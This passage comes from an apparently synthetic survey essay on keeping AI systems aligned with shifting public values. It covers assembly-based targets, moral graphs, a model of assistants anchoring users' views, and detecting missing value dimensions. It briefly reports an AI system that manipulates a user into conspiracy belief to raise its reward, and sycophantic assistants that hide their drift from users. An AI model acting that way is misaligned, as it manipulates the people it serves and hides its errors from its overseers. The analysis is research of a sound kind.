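A list's most serious fault is that it doesn't cover questions nobody has asked. A system with positions on tariffs and immigration quotas still has to respond when a user asks about temporary work permits. It will probably infer a position from which opinions go together in its training data. If so, the system still relies on axes, but nobody has written them down or checked how old they are.

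### Four designs and the changes that would defeat them

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wanted to replace a model's own preferences with those of a citizens' assembly, which they simulated with a language model. They wrote 12,746 questions about which of two outcomes is better, drawing on 373 outcomes that ranged from a national carbon tax to receiving a kayak. Llama 3.3 70B answered each question as six citizens, whose ages, jobs, incomes and other details came from census data. The researchers then trained a smaller model to match the share of the six who chose each outcome. On questions held back from training, the smaller model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

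This target is written as issue positions, but it contains a left–right axis. The researchers randomly made each simulated citizen a Democrat or a Republican, with no independents. They told the model not to assume that Democrats hold far-left views or that Republicans hold moderate ones. They then judged political bias by looking at a map with two fitted axes.

This design would fail under all three kinds of change, including simple movement. Llama's training data ends in December 2023, so the simulated citizens can't reflect later changes in opinion, and running the assembly again in 2030 would mostly reproduce the old answers. Party labels would also help little with a new issue that split both parties. Mazeika and colleagues call the method preliminary. Using real citizens would fix much of the problem, but six people per question would still be too few, since the standard error is 20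 percentage points when opinion is evenly divided.

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to propose statements about how an AI should behave and to vote on them, according to *C3AI* (2025). The researchers used the votes to select statements, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, and trained a model on these principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this as a kind of majority rule. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, describe it as "bridging", which favours statements with support in every cluster of participants over those with the most votes in total.

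Bridging makes the target depend on how people are grouped. Suppose participants form a group of 70 and a group of 30. Statement A has the support of 90% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller one, while statement B has 60% support in both. A has more votes, 69 to 60, but B is the better bridge. Now suppose the same 100 people regroup around a different disagreement into two groups of 50, and B has 95% support in one and 25% in the other. Nobody has changed their mind about B, but it no longer bridges the groups. Readers of a constitution that stores B as a principle, without the votes, can't detect this change.

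Movement along existing axes is less of a problem, because researchers can hold another vote. When an axis is replaced, the principles might not cover the new issue or might be too vague to settle it. Klingefjord and colleagues quote statements from the process such as "The AI should always do the right thing", which will never go out of date but gives a model very little guidance.

Their own design, the moral graph, stores more specific judgments. A chatbot interviews people about a situation, such as a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion, and summarises what each person thinks matters on a "values card". One card might be about helping her make her own choice, and another about helping her find people with more life experience. Participants then judge which of two cards is wiser for that situation. Each entry in the graph consists of a situation, two cards and the participants'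 judgment. In a trial with 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions, 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value was not voted the wisest.

A rotation would do little damage to the graph, because none of its entries refers to a political side. Movement could reverse some of the judgments, but another round of interviews would show this. Replacement is the biggest threat to the design, because a new issue brings situations for which nobody has compared the cards. The high agreement may also be partly due to the kind of question asked. People who disagree about whether abortion should be legal can agree on how to treat a frightened girl, so the graph may be much more useful for giving advice than for making policy. Klingefjord and colleagues have not yet trained a model on the graph.

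*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects to storing values as ordinary text because political slogans can take over such a system. A slogan usually stands for whatever opinions go with it at the time. A model given the principle "respect traditional family values" would probably have opposed same-sex marriage in 2004, when few Republicans supported it. By 2022, when more than half did, the same words were a much less reliable guide. A rotation can therefore change what a slogan implies without changing the text.

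They also object to storing only preferences, because a ranking doesn't include the reasons behind it. The rejection of slavery would look like any other change of taste. They propose recording how values support one another, so that a system can distinguish changes people would endorse on reflection from changes due to pressure or manipulation. This could help with the invented case in which conservatives reverse their position on immigration and favour an open border because they still care about business and employers want workers.

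People who picked up their opinions as one of Converse's packages may not know the reasons for them, but they will probably still give an answer if an interviewer asks why. When the package changes, they may give new reasons that sound just as sincere, and the system would record a considered change of values when they had only followed their party. Edelman and colleagues admit that their approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

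### Keeping the answers and refitting the axes

A developer can use both kinds of target. The system could store people's original answers and any reasons they gave, and use axes only as a summary that analysts recalculate after each survey. If the axes stopped fitting the answers, people would decide what to do.

Keeping the original answers seems clearly worthwhile. Sorensen and colleagues found that a person's past answers predicted their other answers better than any summary did. Short written descriptions of people's values, which people can read and correct, kept more than 70% of the usable information, but the rest is lost if the developer deletes the answers. With the original answers, an analyst can also fit new axes to old surveys. The main drawback is the risk to privacy, because a long list of someone's opinions can be enough to identify them.

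Detecting a poor fit is harder. In the constructed electorate, the share of variation inside the old plane falls from 100% to 45% after the replacement, an obvious drop. But Lauderdale and colleagues' two axes captured only 24% of the variation in ordinary times. If those axes captured none of the variation on two questions about a new issue in a 50-question survey, the overall share would fall only from 24% to 23%. Analysts therefore need to check the fit for each question.

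Analysts also need to distinguish a new axis from the single-issue opinions that are always present. One way is to subtract the answers that the old axes predict and check whether what remains is correlated across issues. If people's remaining views on work permits predict their remaining views on housing and wages, the old axes are missing a dimension, but if the remaining views are unrelated, people have separate opinions on each issue. A rotation of the axes leaves no such pattern, so analysts have to detect it from the angle of the leading axis.

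Surveying the same people at least three times would help separate real change from noise. Lauderdale and colleagues explain that if opinions are changing, a person's answers in the first and second surveys will be more alike than those in the first and third, whereas if the differences are only noise, both pairs will be equally alike. The surveys should also ask people to describe in their own words what they disagree about, in case the questionnaire has missed an issue.

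Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, built some of these parts for a different purpose. They asked 35 people and 12 language models to sort 140 moral statements into nine columns by priority, and to give reasons for the 16 most extreme placements. They fitted three dimensions to the people's rankings and compared the models with those dimensions. They reported no dimension-based alignment score for a model whose repeated rankings varied too little to fit three dimensions. They also found that a model could score well overall but match people poorly on particular kinds of values. Because they kept the human dimensions fixed, their check would not reveal a change in people's values. They treat the models' reasons as explanations produced after the fact, and it would be sensible to treat most people's reasons the same way.

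If such an alarm followed the 45-degree rotation, people would have to decide whether the developer who wrote "+1 on the leading axis" wanted (1, 0) or (0.71, 0.71). If it followed a replacement, they would have to choose new questions and decide what the system should do about the third issue until enough people had answered them. They could tell the system to present the main positions without favouring one, but they would first need some idea of what those positions were.

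## A model of AI systems that follow changing norms

An assistant that someone uses every day may change that person's values, so its measurements of what the person wants partly reflect its own influence. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a mathematical model of this feedback loop. The model makes precise the claim that an AI system can follow a person's values as they move by measuring them again. It keeps the same axes throughout, so it doesn't cover the replacement of axes unless someone extends it.

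### People, assistants and their environment

The model simulates 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant. It describes each pair with three points in a 60-dimensional space: the person's values $V$, the assistant's estimate of those values $M$, and the values $E$ that would serve the person best in the current social environment. The best values are the same for everyone on 40 of the dimensions and depend on the person's community on the other 20.

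At each step, the person's values and the assistant's estimate change as follows:

$$V_{t+1}=V_t+\text{noise}+w_s(\bar V_t-V_t)+\alpha(M_t-V_t)+w_l(E_t-V_t)$$

$$M_{t+1}=(1-\lambda)M_t+\lambda V_t$$

The noise represents people trying things out for themselves. $\bar V$ is the average of the values held by the person's neighbours in a social network, and $w_s$ (0.05 by default) is how strongly those neighbours influence the person. The person also learns from experience which values work well, at a rate $w_l$ (0.05). At each step, the assistant closes a fraction $\lambda$ (its learning rate, 0.1) of the gap between its estimate and the person's values.

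The remaining term, $\alpha(M-V)$, is the assistant's influence on the person, with a default strength $\alpha$ of 0.1. The paper calls $\alpha$ "alignment strength" because an assistant that sticks closely to its picture of the person keeps giving advice that fits it. That picture is an average of the person's past values, so the advice pulls the person back towards those values.

For example, suppose a person and their neighbours are all at 0.5 on one axis, the assistant's estimate is 0.4, and the best position is now 1.0. Experience moves the person up by 0.025 and the assistant pulls them down by 0.01, so they end the step at 0.515 instead of 0.525.

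The real strength of this pull is uncertain. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. That is good evidence that AI can change people's views, but in the model, assistants hold people to their old ones. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) comes closer to testing that effect. It found sudden and lasting drops in diversity after the release of new GPT versions, though other changes at the same time could also have caused them.

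### How far behind people and assistants fall

Suppose the best values drift steadily in one direction at speed $v$. After a while, the person and the assistant both move at that speed too, each some distance behind. The assistant moves by $\lambda(V-M)$ per step, and setting this equal to $v$ gives the steady gap between person and assistant:

$$V-M=\frac{v}{\lambda}$$

In the best case for re-measuring, a drift of 0.002 per step and a learning rate of 0.1 give a gap of 0.02 that never grows.

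The person also has to move by $v$ per step, while the assistant pulls back by $\alpha v/\lambda$. (Neighbours pull one another equally, so their influence cancels out in the population's average.) Learning from experience has to supply both amounts, so $w_l(E-V)=v+\alpha v/\lambda$, and the person's lag behind the environment is

$$E-V=\frac{v(\alpha+\lambda)}{\lambda w_l}$$

The table applies these formulas to the default settings. The last column uses the same equations to show how quickly people recover from a sudden change.

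| Assistant's influence $\alpha$ | Gap between person and assistant | Person's lag behind the environment | Steps to halve the remaining lag after a shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 89 |

An auditor who compared assistants only with their users would find the same small gap in all three rows, even though people in the last row are six times as far behind as people in the first. People lag less when the assistant learns faster. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the lag from 0.08 to 0.048, close to its value with no influence.

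Tomašev and colleagues prove that, under steady drift, people do worse the stronger the assistant's influence is. This almost follows from the model's assumptions. An assistant carries out tasks equally faithfully whatever its influence, so its influence does harm and brings no benefit. The assistant is also always further behind the drift than its user, so delegating a task to it never helps. The basic model leaves out the possibility that a more capable assistant is worth using despite somewhat outdated values.

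The environment can also slow down if institutions respond to public opinion. If they adjust at the same rate as people learn (0.05), norms change at half the speed that outside events alone would produce, or a third with the default AI influence. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation".

### Sudden shocks and an adaptive remedy

In one set of simulations, the best values jumped by 0.8 in a random direction. People took longer to regain 90% of their earlier wellbeing when the assistants' influence was stronger. Recovery times increased sharply when the assistants had strong influence ($\alpha$ above 0.25) and learned slowly ($\lambda$ below 0.1).

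A second experiment used a jump of 1.5 and ran for 150 steps. People with weakly influential assistants ($\alpha=0.1$) recovered quickly, but those with strongly influential ones ($\alpha=0.5$) stayed far from the new best values. They kept using their assistants, which still agreed with them.

The paper describes the second group as trapped, but "lock-in" here means a very slow recovery. The paper also proves that people in the model always recover from a single shock, however strong the influence. With the default settings, the equations imply that about 37% of the distance would remain for this group at the end of the experiment, compared with 6% for the weakly influenced group.

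The proposed remedy is to let the assistant's influence vary:

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}=-\eta\,\alpha\,\lVert V-E\rVert^2+\kappa(\alpha_{\text{target}}-\alpha)$$

The first term reduces the influence when the person is far from the best values, and the second returns it to its usual level afterwards. The constants $\eta$ and $\kappa$ set how fast each happens. In a simulation with only this change, the assistant's estimate stayed near the old values, and the assistant pulled the person back toward them once its influence returned. Raising $\lambda$ at the same time largely prevented this.

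Both adjustments depend on the distance between the person's values and the best values, which nobody can observe. Tomašev and colleagues say that a real system would have to use indirect signals instead, and that very rapid updating could make an assistant swing back and forth.

The model also defines the right direction as whichever way the environment moves, so it doesn't distinguish good drift from bad. If a society began to persecute a minority, $E$ would move toward persecution, and the people who followed it fastest would do best. The remedy would then weaken the assistants' hold on people's earlier values when that hold might have been most useful. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this problem and accept that attachment to old values can sometimes protect people.

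The paper lists several other simplifications in its model. Values change linearly, so nobody reacts against an argument by becoming more extreme. Everyone has an assistant, and all the assistants work the same way. Nobody is born or dies, so the model leaves out generational replacement, which produced part of the change in American views on same-sex relationships.

### A direction the assistant does not represent

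Most of the change in these simulations is movement along fixed axes, because the same shift in the environment affects everyone. Rotation could also occur if the communities' best values drifted in different directions. This would do little harm, since each assistant tracks its user on all 60 axes regardless of which one divides people most.

The paper doesn't model a replacement, but we can extend its model to do so by letting the assistant represent only some of the directions in which values can change. Suppose people gradually start to care about how farm animals live, but the assistant's user profiles can't record this. People drift at speed $v$ both in a direction the assistant represents and in one it doesn't. We assume for now that the assistant has no influence on them.

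In the represented direction, the gap $g$ grows by $v$ per step and the assistant closes a share $\lambda$ of it:

$$\frac{dg}{dt}=v-\lambda g,\qquad g(t)=\frac{v}{\lambda}\left(1-e^{-\lambda t}\right)$$

It levels off at $v/\lambda$, as before. In the missing direction, the assistant's estimate stays at zero, so the gap is just the distance people have travelled:

$$g(t)=vt$$

| Steps | Gap in a represented direction | Gap in the missing direction |
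|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 2.0 |

The learning rate doesn't appear in the second formula, so updating faster makes no difference. A gap of 2.0 is also very large, since the paper keeps the shared values between −1 and 1 after a shock, and 2.0 is the full width of that range.

Drift can cause trouble even if only part of it lies in a missing direction. If the speed in that direction were only a tenth as high, 0.0002 per step, the gap there would still exceed the other gap after 100 steps.

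These figures assume a steady drift. In most of the paper's simulations, the environment instead takes each step in a random direction, so many of the steps cancel out. If people's values changed like that, the gap after 1,000 steps would typically be about 0.06 in the missing directions, compared with about 0.005 in the represented ones. The gap in the missing directions would still grow without limit, but much more slowly than under a steady drift.

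Averages can also hide the problem. If half the population comes to care more about farm animals and the other half reacts by caring less, the average stays at zero. A system that followed the average person would seem to have no gap, although every individual would be 2.0 away from its estimate.

The paper's appendices extend the model but keep its axes fixed. They add people who ignore anyone too different from themselves, people with unusually large influence, assistants that filter what their users learn about the world, and assistants that train on one another's output. One version lets people belong to several communities at once, which adds more sets of best values within the same space. Another adds a constitution written by the developer that pulls every user towards a single point, which is also defined only on the existing axes.

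### Two earlier approaches

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a person at each moment by a cognitive state $\theta$ from a set $\Theta$, without using axes. Each state has its own reward function, which scores the AI system's actions, and those actions can move the person from one state to another.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, and he scores being shown one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, who scores each further one at +100. A system that maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's states should count. Every rule either rewards some influence that seems undesirable or makes the system too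 cautious to be much use.

The states in $\Theta$ can differ in any way, so one of them could include a concern for farm animals from the start. This makes the approach more flexible in this respect than a list of 60 numbers. But $\Theta$ cannot gain a state that the analyst left out, and Carroll and colleagues assume that the analyst knows the whole set and how people move within it. They admit that a real system would have to learn this.

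The example also shows a limit to re-measuring values on fixed axes. Once Bob believes conspiracy theories, he will say he wants more of them, so retraining the system on his new answers would only confirm the change.

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained language models on texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st, and used each model as a stand-in for the people of its time. An AI system then has to follow the values of these stand-ins from one century to the next. This comes closer to a representation that can grow, because the values are stored in the parameters of a language model, which can pick up any new concern that people wrote about.

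To score an AI system, Qiu and colleagues put 5,104 questions to each model and reduce the answers to 19 fixed dimensions. They then measure how closely the system's 19 numbers point in the same direction as the stand-in's. A system could miss a new moral concern completely and lose no points if the concern didn't affect those answers.

The methods that forecast future values have the same restriction, because they extend past trends in people's choices between pairs of responses, and the pairs have to be the same in every century. Qiu and colleagues call their results exploratory and say the stand-ins had limited ability to reflect historical trends.

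A defender of AI assistants could reply that they don't need 60 numbers, or even 19, because an assistant based on a language model can keep notes in plain English and write "worries about farm animals" as soon as the user mentions it. This is an advantage, but the assistant may not use what it has written down. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 leading models on months of simulated conversation in which life events changed the user's preferences. One simulated user liked Socratic discussion until becoming a chief executive, and then wanted direct frameworks. All 25 models sometimes answered according to a preference the user no longer had.

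### Detecting a missing axis from prediction errors

An assistant without a missing axis should make worse and worse predictions as people move along it. Robotics researchers have tried to use such errors as a warning. In Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, a robot arm learns what people care about by watching how they guide it. It assumes that the probability of a demonstration $u$ is

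$$P(u\mid\theta,\beta)\propto e^{-\beta C_\theta(u)}$$

where $C_\theta(u)$ is the cost of the demonstration to someone with priorities $\theta$, and $\beta$ measures how consistently people choose low-cost movements. Most earlier methods fixed $\beta$ in advance. Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with $\theta$. If $\beta$ comes out low for every possible $\theta$, none of the robot's known features explains what the person is doing.

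Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee. The robot's features included distance from a laptop but not distance from the person's body. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations produced high confidence in the right explanation. When they kept it away from their own bodies, confidence was low for every explanation, as it should have been.

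The method was less reliable when the person stood in a different place. Some paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot confidently concluded that the laptop was what mattered. An assistant could make the same mistake with a user who stops eating beef for the sake of animals. If its profile of the user includes health but not animal welfare, it may conclude that the user is worried about cholesterol and suggest chicken. More evidence helps, as it did for the robot. If the user also rejects the chicken but accepts a rich cheese pie, health is no longer a good explanation.

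*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) uses the same measure of confidence to decide when to add a feature. When confidence falls below a threshold, the robot stops adjusting its existing priorities and learns a new feature. Its representation can therefore gain a dimension, unlike the fixed space in Tomašev and colleagues' model.

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026), a recent method for language models, uses prediction errors more conservatively. It trains a small network to choose which of several models' responses a user will like best. When a prediction is further off than usual for that user, the method lowers the network's confidence about the features of the chosen response and leaves its confidence about other features unchanged. In tests with data from 1,500 users, half of whom suddenly reversed their preferences, PEARL scored 4.0 points higher than always picking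 the response that appeared best.

The test covers reversals, so it shows that errors can help a system follow sudden change along directions it already represents. Retraining can also change what the network's 128 internal features mean, but the network can only build them from the information it receives about users and responses. A concern that isn't reflected in that information will still look like noise.

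People's choices are noisy enough to obscure a new concern. *DRACULA* (2026) studied people choosing what they wanted from AI agents that research a topic and write a report. When people chose again, their new choices predicted their original ones with a score of 0.672, where 1 is perfect. GPT-5, using each person's history, scored 0.664, about the same as people's own repeated choices.

Some of this inconsistency had a reason. One user asked for a report to begin with definitions of fall detection, which suited the intended audience, but later didn't want them because the user was now the reader. A system that didn't track who a report was for would have treated the difference as a change of mind or a random error.

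A personal assistant also observes only one person. Its errors may show that its model of that user is missing something, but a developer would have to compare errors across many users to find out whether the user has an unusual opinion or belongs to a new division in society.

### How influence can hide the errors

The assistant's influence can stop people from moving along a missing axis, which makes the axis harder to detect. In the extended model, suppose the best values drift in the missing direction at 0.002 per step and people follow them by learning from experience. Without any influence from the assistant, people are at 1.96 after 1,000 steps, while the assistant is still at zero and makes very large errors.

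Now suppose the assistant has its default influence and treats its users as if nothing had changed, for instance by continuing to suggest beef recipes. People then move at only

$$\frac{w_l}{\alpha+w_l}\,v=\frac{0.05}{0.15}\,v=\frac{v}{3}$$

After 1,000 steps they are at about 0.66. The assistant's error is a third of what it would have been, but people's lag behind the environment has grown from 0.04 to 1.34.

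People reach only 0.33 if they also get half of their information about the world through the assistant, a case covered in one of the paper's appendices. The assistant seems to represent its users fairly accurately, mainly because it has kept them from changing.

Users may not alert the developer either. In the paper's model, people use an assistant less as the gap between their values and its estimate of them grows. At a gap of 0.66, they would use it only 11% of the time, which a developer would surely notice. But a sycophantic assistant, which flatters users and agrees with whatever they say, can hide the gap from them. If it hid 90% of the squared gap, people would still use it 80% of the time.

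Developers could avoid much of this problem by surveying people who don't use the assistant. In the extended model, non-users would be at 1.96 and users at 0.66, a difference that doesn't depend on how well the assistant predicts its own users. But the survey would have to include questions about the new issue, and people who avoid AI may differ from other people for other reasons. The comparison would also get weaker as more people used assistants, because non-users have friends who use them and live under institutions that respond to those friends' opinions.
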